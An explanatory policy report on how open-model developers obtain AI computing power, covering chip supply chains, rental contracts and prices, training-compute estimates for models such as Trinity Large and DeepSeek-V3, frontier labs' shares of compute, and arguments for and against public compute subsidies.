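# Government Policy on Access to Computing Power for Open AI Models and Frontier Labs

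## What access to computing power means for open AI models

In AI policy, access to computing power, or "compute", means a developer's ability to get enough specialised chips for long enough to train, adapt and run AI models. A few cloud companies own most compute, and much of what they own now serves a few developers of closed models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the use of their models but keep the models themselves private. Open developers put their models online for anyone to download. Several governments already subsidise compute for researchers and small firms, but people disagree about whether and how governments should do the same for open developers.

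The common measures of compute are the number of chips, chip time, and the number of arithmetic operations. Chip counts are often given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used chip from 2022) that would do the same work. Chip time is measured in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Rental prices and public grants usually use this unit. Researchers state the size of a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

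Suppose 30 people want to train a large language model from scratch and publish it. They have some money from investors and know how to train models, but they own no data centre. Arcee AI, a small American startup, did something similar in early 2026 when it released Trinity Large, a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called "weights"). *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips in a cluster managed by another company, Prime Intellect. The Decoder reports that the run took 33 days. Suppose the 30 people also want about 2,000 chips for about a month.

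### From designer to data centre

Nvidia is the largest designer of AI chips, with over 66% of the AI compute in use in late 2025 according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have smaller shares. Most designers own no factories and send their blueprints to TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that makes nearly all leading AI chips. To etch the finest circuits, TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to build. TSMC then joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind that comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

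Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps. In late 2024 that was packaging, which joins the processor and memory. During 2025 it became memory, and the shortage will probably last through 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Four American designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025, and they still take 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging. The 30 people have nothing to ask for in chip production, because they have no chip design and a factory slot would be useless without memory.

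Finished chips go to data-centre owners. Google installs most of its own chips in its own data centres. Nvidia sells to the hyperscalers, which are the largest cloud and data-centre owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), and to "neoclouds", younger companies such as CoreWeave that buy chips and rent them out. A few developers own their machines, but most rent. Sastry, Heim and colleagues observed in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most major developers of large models were either subsidiaries of Amazon, Microsoft or Google or had "compute partnerships" with them. That includes most of the frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models. So when the 30 people ask a big cloud company for chips, that company may own or partner with one of their competitors.

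### What open developers release

An AI model described as "open" may be either open-weight or fully open. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. These are enough to use and modify the model, but not to reproduce it or find out what it was trained on. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and methods. Ai2, an American non-profit institute, builds fully open models because it believes that researchers who lack the weights, data and methods can only study a black box.

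Many models fall in between. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek R1, whose Chinese developers published the weights and training methods but no training data. Meta released the weights of Llama 2, but the Open Source Initiative, which maintains an influential definition of open-source AI, does not recognise the model as open source. Under that definition, people must be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. Developers must provide "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data but not the full data, and people still argue over whether that is enough.

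Nathan Lambert, who works on Ai2's models, pointed out in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models* that anyone who wants to train a model can download the best fully open dataset, though he doubted it would be quite as good as the one Arcee's data partner had prepared. A new 30-person team could save months by using that dataset. With weights alone, the team could build on a finished model but wouldn't have the recipe for training one.

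### Why a free download still needs scarce chips

Ordinary open-source software spreads at almost no cost because copying it takes nothing away from anyone, and the same is true of a model's weights once they exist. Sastry and colleagues base much of their case on how chips differ. They argue that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and hard to withhold, while a chip in use for one job is unavailable for others, and its owner can refuse access.

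A model requires such chips at three stages. Initial training needs the most at once, often thousands working together for weeks. Post-training, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant or specialist, usually needs far fewer. When Arcee did only post-training, customising other developers' open models for business clients, 64 H100s were "pretty sufficient", its technical head Lucas Atkins told Interconnects. Even so, a shortage can limit post-training. Initial training of Trinity Large used up most of Arcee's time on the big cluster, so the first version had only light post-training, and Sirovatka and colleagues call it a preliminary release.

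Running a model, which is called inference, requires chips for as long as anyone uses it. Trinity Large is free to download, but a student may not have the hardware to run it. Its 400 billion parameters fill 400 gigabytes when stored at one byte each, and an Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. Three H200s can just hold the model, with little room left for the text it is processing. Sirovatka and colleagues measured its speed on a server with eight. Only 13 billion of the parameters are active for any one fragment of text, which makes the model fast, but the rest still have to be held in memory.

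Openness saves compute because once somebody has trained a model, nobody else has to repeat the training. Smith and colleagues say that this reuse softens the effects of unequal access to chips, but that limited compute still restricts who can take part. If the 30 people only wanted to adapt an existing model, a few dozen chips might be enough, but they would then depend on someone with a large cluster continuing to give models away. Arcee started training its own models because the supply of open models had become unreliable. Meta had pulled back, the best open models increasingly came from China, and many of Arcee's American customers did not want to use those.

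### Where the 30 people can ask

Developers of open models could buy chips, but 2,048 H100s at the launch price of $34,000 each would cost about $70 million, before networking, the building and some two megawatts of electricity, for a month's work. By comparison, Arcee spent $20 million in total on four models, including salaries and data. Buyers may also have to wait for their chips. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) reports that deliveries can take three to four months. Owning or reserving chips suits a company with steady use for them, such as Juspay, a payments firm in Bengaluru. Juspay does about 95% of its AI-assisted coding with open models on chips it controls, but says it cannot get enough chips.

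Developers usually rent computing power, and the length of the contract matters as much as the price. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts and typically rent 24,000 chips or more at a time. Neoclouds like these deals because they can borrow the money to build against five years of promised rent. They can't borrow against a one-month rental of 2,048 chips.

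Smaller labs mostly sign for one to three years. Even a one-year contract is much longer than our group needs. Its training run takes about 1.6 million GPU-hours (2,048 chips for 33 days), but a one-year contract for the same chips commits it to 17.9 million, eleven times as many. At $2.35 an hour, the one-year rate for an H100 in March 2026, that is $42 million instead of $3.8 million. (An H100 is slower than a B300, so the ratio is more informative than the dollar amounts.) Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports that cloud providers now also ask for upfront payments, often as high as 30%, and sometimes for a guarantor. On a $42 million contract, a 30% upfront payment is nearly $13 million, due at signing.

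The group might sublet the other eleven months, but it would then take on a landlord's risks. It might instead be the subtenant. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported in December 2026 that some startups had rented more than they turned out to need. A month on one of their surplus clusters could suit the 30 people, provided the cluster is large enough.

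On-demand rental, by the hour and without commitment, would suit open-model developers best. Much of it is capacity left over from longer contracts. Providers rarely change the posted price, so when chips are short, capacity sells out. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of chip. When it asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none to offer. A startup backed by the investor Y Combinator needed 120 chips for a two-month run and could not find a suitable contract; Y Combinator has since set up a cluster for its own companies. Finding 2,048 of the newest chips in one place is much harder, and Atkins said it took Arcee "quite a while". Arcee later secured capital and compute from an infrastructure partner, Hindustan Times reports, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre ran late.

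Compute credits are prepaid chip time or model use that the holder can spend only with the supplier that grants them. Venture-backed startups often get them free. Rahul Agarwalla, an investor in India, told Kawale and Srivastav that because of credits, affordability "is not an issue in the first year", and that the problem is access. Credits can pay for available chips, but they don't give the holder priority in the queue.

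The last option is public compute, which a government owns, pays for or arranges, and allocates by its own criteria. The United States, Britain and the European Union all run shared computing programmes, and Ai2 won $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build open models for science. Our group may not qualify, because it is a company and much of this money is for research, or it may qualify for far fewer chips than it needs. Governments can also buy credits from cloud companies and pass them on. Sastry and colleagues note that this is quicker than setting up a public computer but can strengthen the largest cloud providers.

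### Two neighbouring disputes

Whether the 30 people should get chips is a separate question from whether they should be free to publish what they train. A government might pay for the group's training run but require safety tests before release, or it might pay for nothing and leave release unrestricted. Anyone can alter open weights after downloading them, with no central control, and the debate over restricting release is largely about how much risk this adds to what closed models and existing technology already make possible.

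Export controls determine which countries may buy chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened and loosened the rules several times. These rules don't determine whether, inside a country with plenty of chips, the next thousand go to OpenAI or to the 30 people. But they do limit the compute of some open developers, because many of the strongest open models come from Chinese labs.

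### Three positions

Some people think the state should secure computing power for open developers. They argue that a market in chips serves whoever can earn the most with them, and that some valuable work earns little. Sastry and colleagues mention research on non-commercial public goods and independent checks on what AI companies claim. The state could offer open developers grants, time on a public computer, or a legal right to rent computing power on fair terms, but someone would have to decide which developers deserved the help.

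Others would leave access to prices and private contracts. Scarcity attracts supply, and according to Epoch AI, the AI compute added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Private firms have also started to fill the gaps. Investors reserve clusters for their startups, and SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* (2026) describes how Nvidia now guarantees some neoclouds a minimum revenue, at a time when financing has become a main obstacle to new capacity. On this view, a group that cannot pay has not yet convinced anyone that its model is worth the chips, and a subsidy would take those chips from someone who would pay more. The argument depends largely on whether willingness to pay is a good measure of the value of something people download for free. Lambert, who wants more open models, concedes that "nobody really has a good business plan" for them.

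A third view is that only a few supervised developers should have access to compute on the largest scale. One proposal would require a licence to use large amounts of compute, so that authorities could act before a dangerous model exists. Critics answer that licences would keep out competitors, concentrate power and tempt the licensed companies to capture their regulator. Such a rule might never affect the 30 people who trained Trinity Large. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a seventy-fifth of that threshold, by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token. A government could subsidise runs of this size and license the largest ones, and the two policies would conflict only if the government lowered the threshold or open developers' training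 runs grew large enough to reach it.

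## How much computing power an open model needs

The figure of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP for Trinity Large comes from a rule of thumb that works for almost any large language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. When a model reads a token, each parameter is used in roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition. In training, the computer then works backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations, for a total of six. In a "mixture-of-experts" model such as Trinity Large, only the active parameters count, so the estimate is 6 × 13 billion active parameters × 17 trillion tokens. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones in the same text, so the true number is slightly higher.

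Converting operations into chip time requires an assumption about speed. An H100 GPU can do at most about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from each other. A well-run cluster might reach 40% of that peak, or about 4 × 10^14 operations per second per GPU, which is 1.44 × 10^18 per GPU-hour.

The last step is to convert GPU-hours into dollars. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a mid-October price of $2.74 an hour in an index of completed rentals and a median of $3.53 among advertised rates. The index gives more weight to large rentals, so it is probably the better guide for a developer who wants thousands of chips. At $2.74, 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 GPU-hours and costs $1.9 million. An estimate like this can easily be wrong by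 a factor of two, but that is small compared with the range of needs, which runs from thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions.

### A small budget and a large one

A British public fund has 160,000 GPU-hours to share out. If one team got all of them on H100s, it could do about 2.3 × 10^23 operations, enough to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 4.8 trillion tokens. The chip time would cost about $440,000 to rent, and a cluster of 2,048 H100s would use it up in a little over three days. A team of 30 that wants to train a model like Trinity Large would need about ten times as many GPU-hours.

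The team could also use the same operations to train a bigger model on less text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) found that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. At that ratio, the British hours would train a model of about 44 billion parameters on 880 billion tokens. Developers who expect many users often choose the smaller model and train it for longer, because each answer then costs less. A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a good laptop.

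The ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), a campaign Nathan Lambert launched in 2025, seeks far more computing power. Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* calls on the United States to maintain at least one lab that trains open models on 10,000 or more leading chips, and preferably several such labs. Each would build mixture-of-experts models of 200 to 600 billion parameters or more, plus a family of smaller ones. Ten thousand H100s running for a year provide 87.6 million GPU-hours, or about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that comes to $240 million.

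Lambert has put the cost at $100 million or more, which is low compared with the $240 million needed to rent the 10,000 chips for a year. A government that budgeted $100 million for renting them would run out of money after five months. If a lab instead bought the chips at the H100's launch price of $34,000 each, they would cost $340 million, or $68 million a year over five years, before networking, buildings and electricity. So $100 million a year is about what a lab might pay if it owned its chips and kept them busy for five years.

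ATOM argues for concentrating computing power because many small projects will not add up to a leading model. If 10,000 H100s were split evenly among a hundred teams, each team would need about a year to perform as many operations as Trinity Large took. That one run would leave no computing power for trying out ideas, and the model would be out of date by the time it was released. A single team with all 10,000 chips could finish the same run in less than four days, so it could test an idea and try another if the first failed.

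### What developers have disclosed

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published unusually detailed figures on the training of its model V3 in December 2024. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule, that takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 2.3 million H100-hours. DeepSeek's technical report gives 2.66 million hours for this stage on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, so the estimate is about 15% too low. Training the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed $2 per hour, DeepSeek calculated that the total of 2.79 million hours cost $5.6 million.

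DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure became famous in early 2025 as the price of a leading AI model. DeepSeek warned in its report that the figure left out all earlier research and experiments, and Interconnects calls it misleading as a measure of what it takes to develop such a model. It is still a good figure for the cost of the final training run alone.

Other developers of open models have since reported final runs of similar size. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss-120b, released with open weights in August 2025, reports 2.1 million H100-hours. Ai2 trained the largest version of its fully open Olmo 3 on 1,024 H100s in about 56 days, or roughly 1.4 million hours including post-training. Arcee's run for Trinity Large took 1.6 million hours on newer chips. At H100 rental prices, each of these runs would cost between $4 million and $8 million, although Arcee's chips cost more to rent.

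Arcee's run also shows that the rule can greatly underestimate the hours needed. Trinity Large should have taken about 920,000 H100-hours under the rule. It took far more hours on B300s, even though their peak speed is more than twice the H100's. Each B300 was therefore doing useful work at little more than half the rate assumed for an H100. Trinity Large activates only about 3% of its parameters for each token, and designs like that tend to keep chips busy moving data instead of calculating. Stoppages may also explain some of the difference. A government that sized a grant from the number of operations alone could give a developer far too few hours.

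### What the final run leaves out

Before a developer commits a cluster to a month-long training run, it trains many small models to compare data mixtures, designs and settings. Some choices that work on a small model fail on a bigger one, so the team repeats promising tests at larger sizes. Long runs also go wrong when chips break or the model suddenly gets worse, and the team has to go back to a saved version and repeat days of work.

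Frontier labs use more chips for experiments than for final training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the other half for research and training. In 2024, research and training took a larger share, most of which went to experiments rather than final runs. Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs.

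OpenAI has kept a final training run small to leave chips free for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why GPT-5, released in 2025, used less compute in its initial training than GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had continued its earlier trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that such a run would have tied up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. He thought that would be "pretty irresponsible", because the company needed the chips for experiments and for its users.

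An open developer also needs computing power for experiments. If it spends in the same proportions as OpenAI did in 2024, it needs more than twice the computing power of its final training run. ATOM's target of 10,000 chips allows for much more than that. A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would use only about 3% of what those chips can do in a year, which leaves room for experiments, several sizes of model and a successor. A team that copies the recipe of a fully open model can manage with much less, because someone else has already run the experiments.

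The computing power used for post-training has grown as well. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) describes initial training as the most resource-intensive stage, and it took 96% of the hours for DeepSeek-V3. But DeepSeek used 147,000 H800-hours to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1, about thirty times as many as it used for V3's post-training. Most of those hours went to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The British fund's 160,000 hours, far too few to train V3, would have just covered turning it into R1.

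Developers also have to test each version on thousands of questions and pay their staff. Interconnects says that top models usually come from teams of fifty to a few hundred people. If each person costs $400,000 a year, a hundred people cost $40 million, a sixth of the rent on ATOM's chips. The proportions are different in a small company like Arcee, where the final run of Trinity Large accounts for $4.4 million of the company's $20 million, even at an H100's price.

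### Do better algorithms make chips less decisive?

Better training methods get the same result from fewer operations. If they improve fast enough, the chips a government buys for open developers may matter less every year.

Training is quickly becoming more efficient. Epoch AI compares the capabilities of leading models with the compute used to train them, and estimates statistically how much of the progress came from more compute and how much from better software. Using this approach, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, two years after DeepSeek-V3, an equally good model would take one thirty-sixth of the operations to train, or about 64,000 GPU-hours, and the British fund could pay for two such models.

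On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), which adds that the count includes post-training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute and that much of the recent progress came from algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much.

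Kaplan also compared how well models predict text after their initial training with how capable they finally became. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equal at predicting text, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's later o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Reinforcement learning made most of the difference. This is encouraging for open developers, who can download someone else's base model and do the later training themselves.

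Initial training is also still improving. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI's data cover 13 models by release date but don't include the compute used to train each one, so the faster fall could be due to better methods, more chips or both.

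Even on Kaplan's figures, chips still matter. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $190 million at H100 prices and use thirty times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's. A Claude model trained with a fifth of that would still have used far more than any of the open runs above. "Most" also allows exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

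The final run also uses a tiny share of Anthropic's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the company was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025. Running at 40% of peak, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in two and a half days. They spend the rest of the year serving customers and running experiments, which are how researchers find better algorithms. IT之家 reports that even McCandlish, who credits algorithms with much of the recent progress, says compute remains an important foundation of AI research. Final runs therefore probably need less compute partly because of research that uses a lot of it, and a lab with few chips will find fewer such improvements of its own.

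An open developer could use other people's findings if they published them, but frontier labs mostly don't. METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this was to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Secrets still leak out over time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* says Chinese labs copy methods that American labs have already proved, train on American models' outputs and pick up ideas from blog posts and gossip. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind without this help. Open developers elsewhere can learn from frontier labs in some of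 the same ways.

Small projects may also miss some of the gains, because many new methods help substantially only in large training runs and do little, or even hurt, in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. The sixfold yearly gain comes from frontier models, so the estimate of 64,000 GPU-hours for a new DeepSeek-V3 is probably too low.

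Whether the objection holds depends on what a government wants to fund. If it wants a good open model for hospitals or schools, at a level frontier labs passed some time ago, the price is falling quickly, so a modest grant buys more each year. If it wants open models to stay close to the frontier, better algorithms help much less, because frontier labs use them too, on a hundred times as many chips. ChinaTalk notes that each step up in capability multiplies the compute needed. Doubling an open lab's chips would therefore close only part of the gap, and a frontier lab that gave up some chips would lose less ground than one might expect.

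### Needs by task

The amount of compute that safety research needs varies widely. A university group that wants to study how Trinity Large behaves, or look for dangerous abilities, can start with one eight-chip server, which costs about $16,000 a month. Frontier labs use far more. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that safety work took 6% of the compute Anthropic devoted to AI research and development in one week of July 2026, even though such work usually needs less compute than training frontier models. If Anthropic gives half its chips to research, as OpenAI did in 2025, that 6% is about 36,000 H100-equivalents. This is a rough guess, but it is more than three times the size of the cluster that ATOM wants for an entire lab.

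The computing power needed for inference depends on how much people use the model. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 26 billion for Trinity Large. If a government offered the model free to a million people, and each used 10,000 tokens a day (a few long conversations), the service would need about 30 H100s on average and more at busy hours. This assumes that the chips run at 10% of peak speed, since they are less efficient at generating text than at training. If the same people ran AI agents that used a million tokens a day each, the service would need about 3,000 H100s. Few open models would need such a service. Linåker and colleagues cite a finding that 1% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, account for 99% of downloads.

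| Task | Example | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model from scratch | 8 billion parameters, 4.8 trillion tokens, one run | 160,000 | $440,000 |
| Training a large open model from scratch | Final run only, as disclosed for 2024–2026 models | 1.4–2.8 million | $4–8 million |
| Training leading open models all year | ATOM's 10,000 chips, with experiments | 88 million | $240 million |
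| Post-training | From 64 chips for a month to DeepSeek-R1 | 47,000–147,000 | $130,000–400,000 |
| Safety research at a university | One eight-chip server for a month | 5,800 | $16,000 |
| Safety research at a frontier lab | Rough estimate for Anthropic, one year | 310 million | $860 million |
| Public inference, light use | Trinity Large, a million people, one year | 260,000 | $720,000 |
| Public inference, AI agents | Trinity Large, a million people, one year | 26 million | $72 million |

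## Who holds AI chips and who gets them when they are scarce

An AI chip may be owned by one company, rented by a second and used by a third. Microsoft, for example, rents some chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. A list of owners therefore shows who decides which company rents the chips next, but finding out whose models the chips are training and running today requires a list of users.

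### The owners

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from chip makers' reported sales and divides the chips among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. It then runs a simulation many times, with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs, and takes the median result.

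The estimate counts a chip as sold once its maker delivers it, often to a server assembler, so some of these chips were not yet running. It leaves out chips smuggled into China. It also converts every chip into H100-equivalents by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which ignores differences in memory and networking. These limitations don't seem large enough to overturn the finding that a few companies own most AI compute.

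Much of that compute is not for rent. Google owns about a quarter of the world total and says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta owns about a tenth and has no cloud division.

### The users

Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute five frontier labs were using in December 2025, whoever owned it:

| Lab | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
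|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Of the five, only OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres over several years; the figure for the end of 2025 was 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) converts that capacity into a number of chips, using the power each chip model draws and a guess at the mix of models. For Anthropic, it relies partly on an internal memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta depend on how the parent companies divide their chips between AI labs, advertising and other uses, which neither discloses in detail. The paper says that some guesswork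 also went into its uncertainty intervals.

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but nobody knows exactly how many were running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes in its main case that chips start running three months after they are sold, which leaves 16 million running and gives the five labs 38%. A six-month delay would leave 12 million running and raise the share to 51%. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it was down to weeks, so the labs' share was probably less than half. The count leaves out chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, which might add another 5% of the world total.

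The rest of the world's AI compute is also in use. Some of it is used to run open-weight models or train smaller developers' models, and some to generate images or choose what people see on Instagram. A team that wants 2,048 H100s for a month is asking for about one in 8,000 of the H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025. The world has enough chips for such a team, so the team's difficulty getting them must come from how owners allocate them.

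### Can two labs take most of the supply?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had quadrupled in each of the previous two years, while the world's roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI asks what would happen if two labs with a 20% share kept growing at that pace. Every year their share would be multiplied by 4/3:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

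If the trend continued, the two labs' combined share of compute would rise from 20% to 27% after one year and 36% after two. It would reach 40% in about two and a half years and a little over 80% in five. The trend would have to end before the sixth year was over, because the share would otherwise exceed 100%. Growth in everyone else's compute would slow well before then. Compute outside the two labs would grow to 2.75 times its size in the first year, but to only 1.28 times its size in the fifth.

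This calculation is an illustration and could easily be wrong as a forecast. OpenAI expects to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold. Allowing for more efficient chips, its compute would grow about 3.3-fold a year. If total compute triples each year, a lab growing at that pace would take more than six years to double its share.

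The labs may run out of money before they use up the remaining supply. Once they held most of it, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the world's spending on AI chips and data centres more than doubled every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. But *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that growth in customers' spending on AI has slowed sharply even though they are using far more of it, because cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic have pushed prices down. Borrowing costs and opposition to data centres are also rising. On the other hand, if Google DeepMind and Meta grow as fast as the two leaders, the frontier labs together will use up the remaining supply sooner.

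### Rents in 2026

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models. Memory also became so expensive that some operators put off building new clusters.

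Rents for newer chips rose much more. Asianet Newsable cites figures from Ornn, which tracks chip rents, that show rents since January up 160% for the H200 (an H100 with more memory), 120% for the B200 (a Blackwell chip) and 35% for the H100. Nebius, a neocloud, raised its on-demand list prices on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. The table compares Nebius's list prices with market prices for 28 November from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

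| Chip | Nebius list price, September 2026 | Nebius list price from 1 October | Market price, 28 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | $2.95 |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | $6.88 |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | $9.52 |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | $10.85 |

At these prices, the 1.6 million B300-hours that Arcee used for Trinity Large would cost nearly $18 million. A B300 costs 3.7 times as much per hour as an H100, but its peak speed is only a little over twice as high. An open developer may therefore get more computing power for its money from older chips, and SemiAnalysis said in the spring that H100s could be the best value for training.

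### Contract terms and priority

Companies that rent out AI chips have demanded longer commitments as well as higher prices. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out* reports that in late 2025 CoreWeave raised prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one. By July 2026, Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, knew of only a few neoclouds that still offered one-year rentals, and some of those wanted a full year's rent upfront. Indian startups also face three-year contracts, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*. Some startups that run models for other companies have begun buying chips because they cannot rent enough, as The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reported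 in November.

Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026) reports that Microsoft required customers to order at least 1,000 Blackwell chips for one year. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, more than five times the hours of Arcee's run. It would cost about $36 million at the $4.08 an hour that Ornn gave for Blackwell in April. Microsoft also gave priority to the roughly 1,000 companies that spend the most on its cloud. Microsoft and Amazon directed chips to their own teams and to large corporate customers, while startups backed by some of Silicon Valley's best-known investors waited.

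### Why the price indices disagree

A price index can stay flat during a shortage if providers keep their posted prices and turn customers away. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an index that blends prices from many sources and gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds. From October 2025 to March 2026, this index slipped from $2.84 to $2.80 per H100-hour, while one-year contract prices rose by almost 40% and on-demand capacity sold out.

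Indices also measure different kinds of deals. In mid-October, the index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while Nebius was asking $4.50. Large customers negotiate lower prices, so a group that wants a few dozen chips will probably pay closer to the list price. S&P Global Energy has started publishing daily prices for four Nvidia chips, but only for on-demand and interruptible rentals. Most chips are rented on longer contracts that the parties keep private.

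The measures differed again in November, when The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. The largest reported fall, 30–40% in a few weeks for some multi-year contracts, came from one unnamed executive, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*. The head of another company, Featherless AI, had agreed contracts at up to 20% below October's average. IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'* reports that SemiAnalysis found a 10% fall over the month in contract prices for B300s and GB300s (B300s in a larger linked system). Ornn recorded an 8.8% fall in on-demand B200 rents between 8 and 24 November, but EconoTimes reported that B200 rents rose 4.7% in the week to 28 November. Both may be right, since NOWnews mentions a small rebound late in the month.

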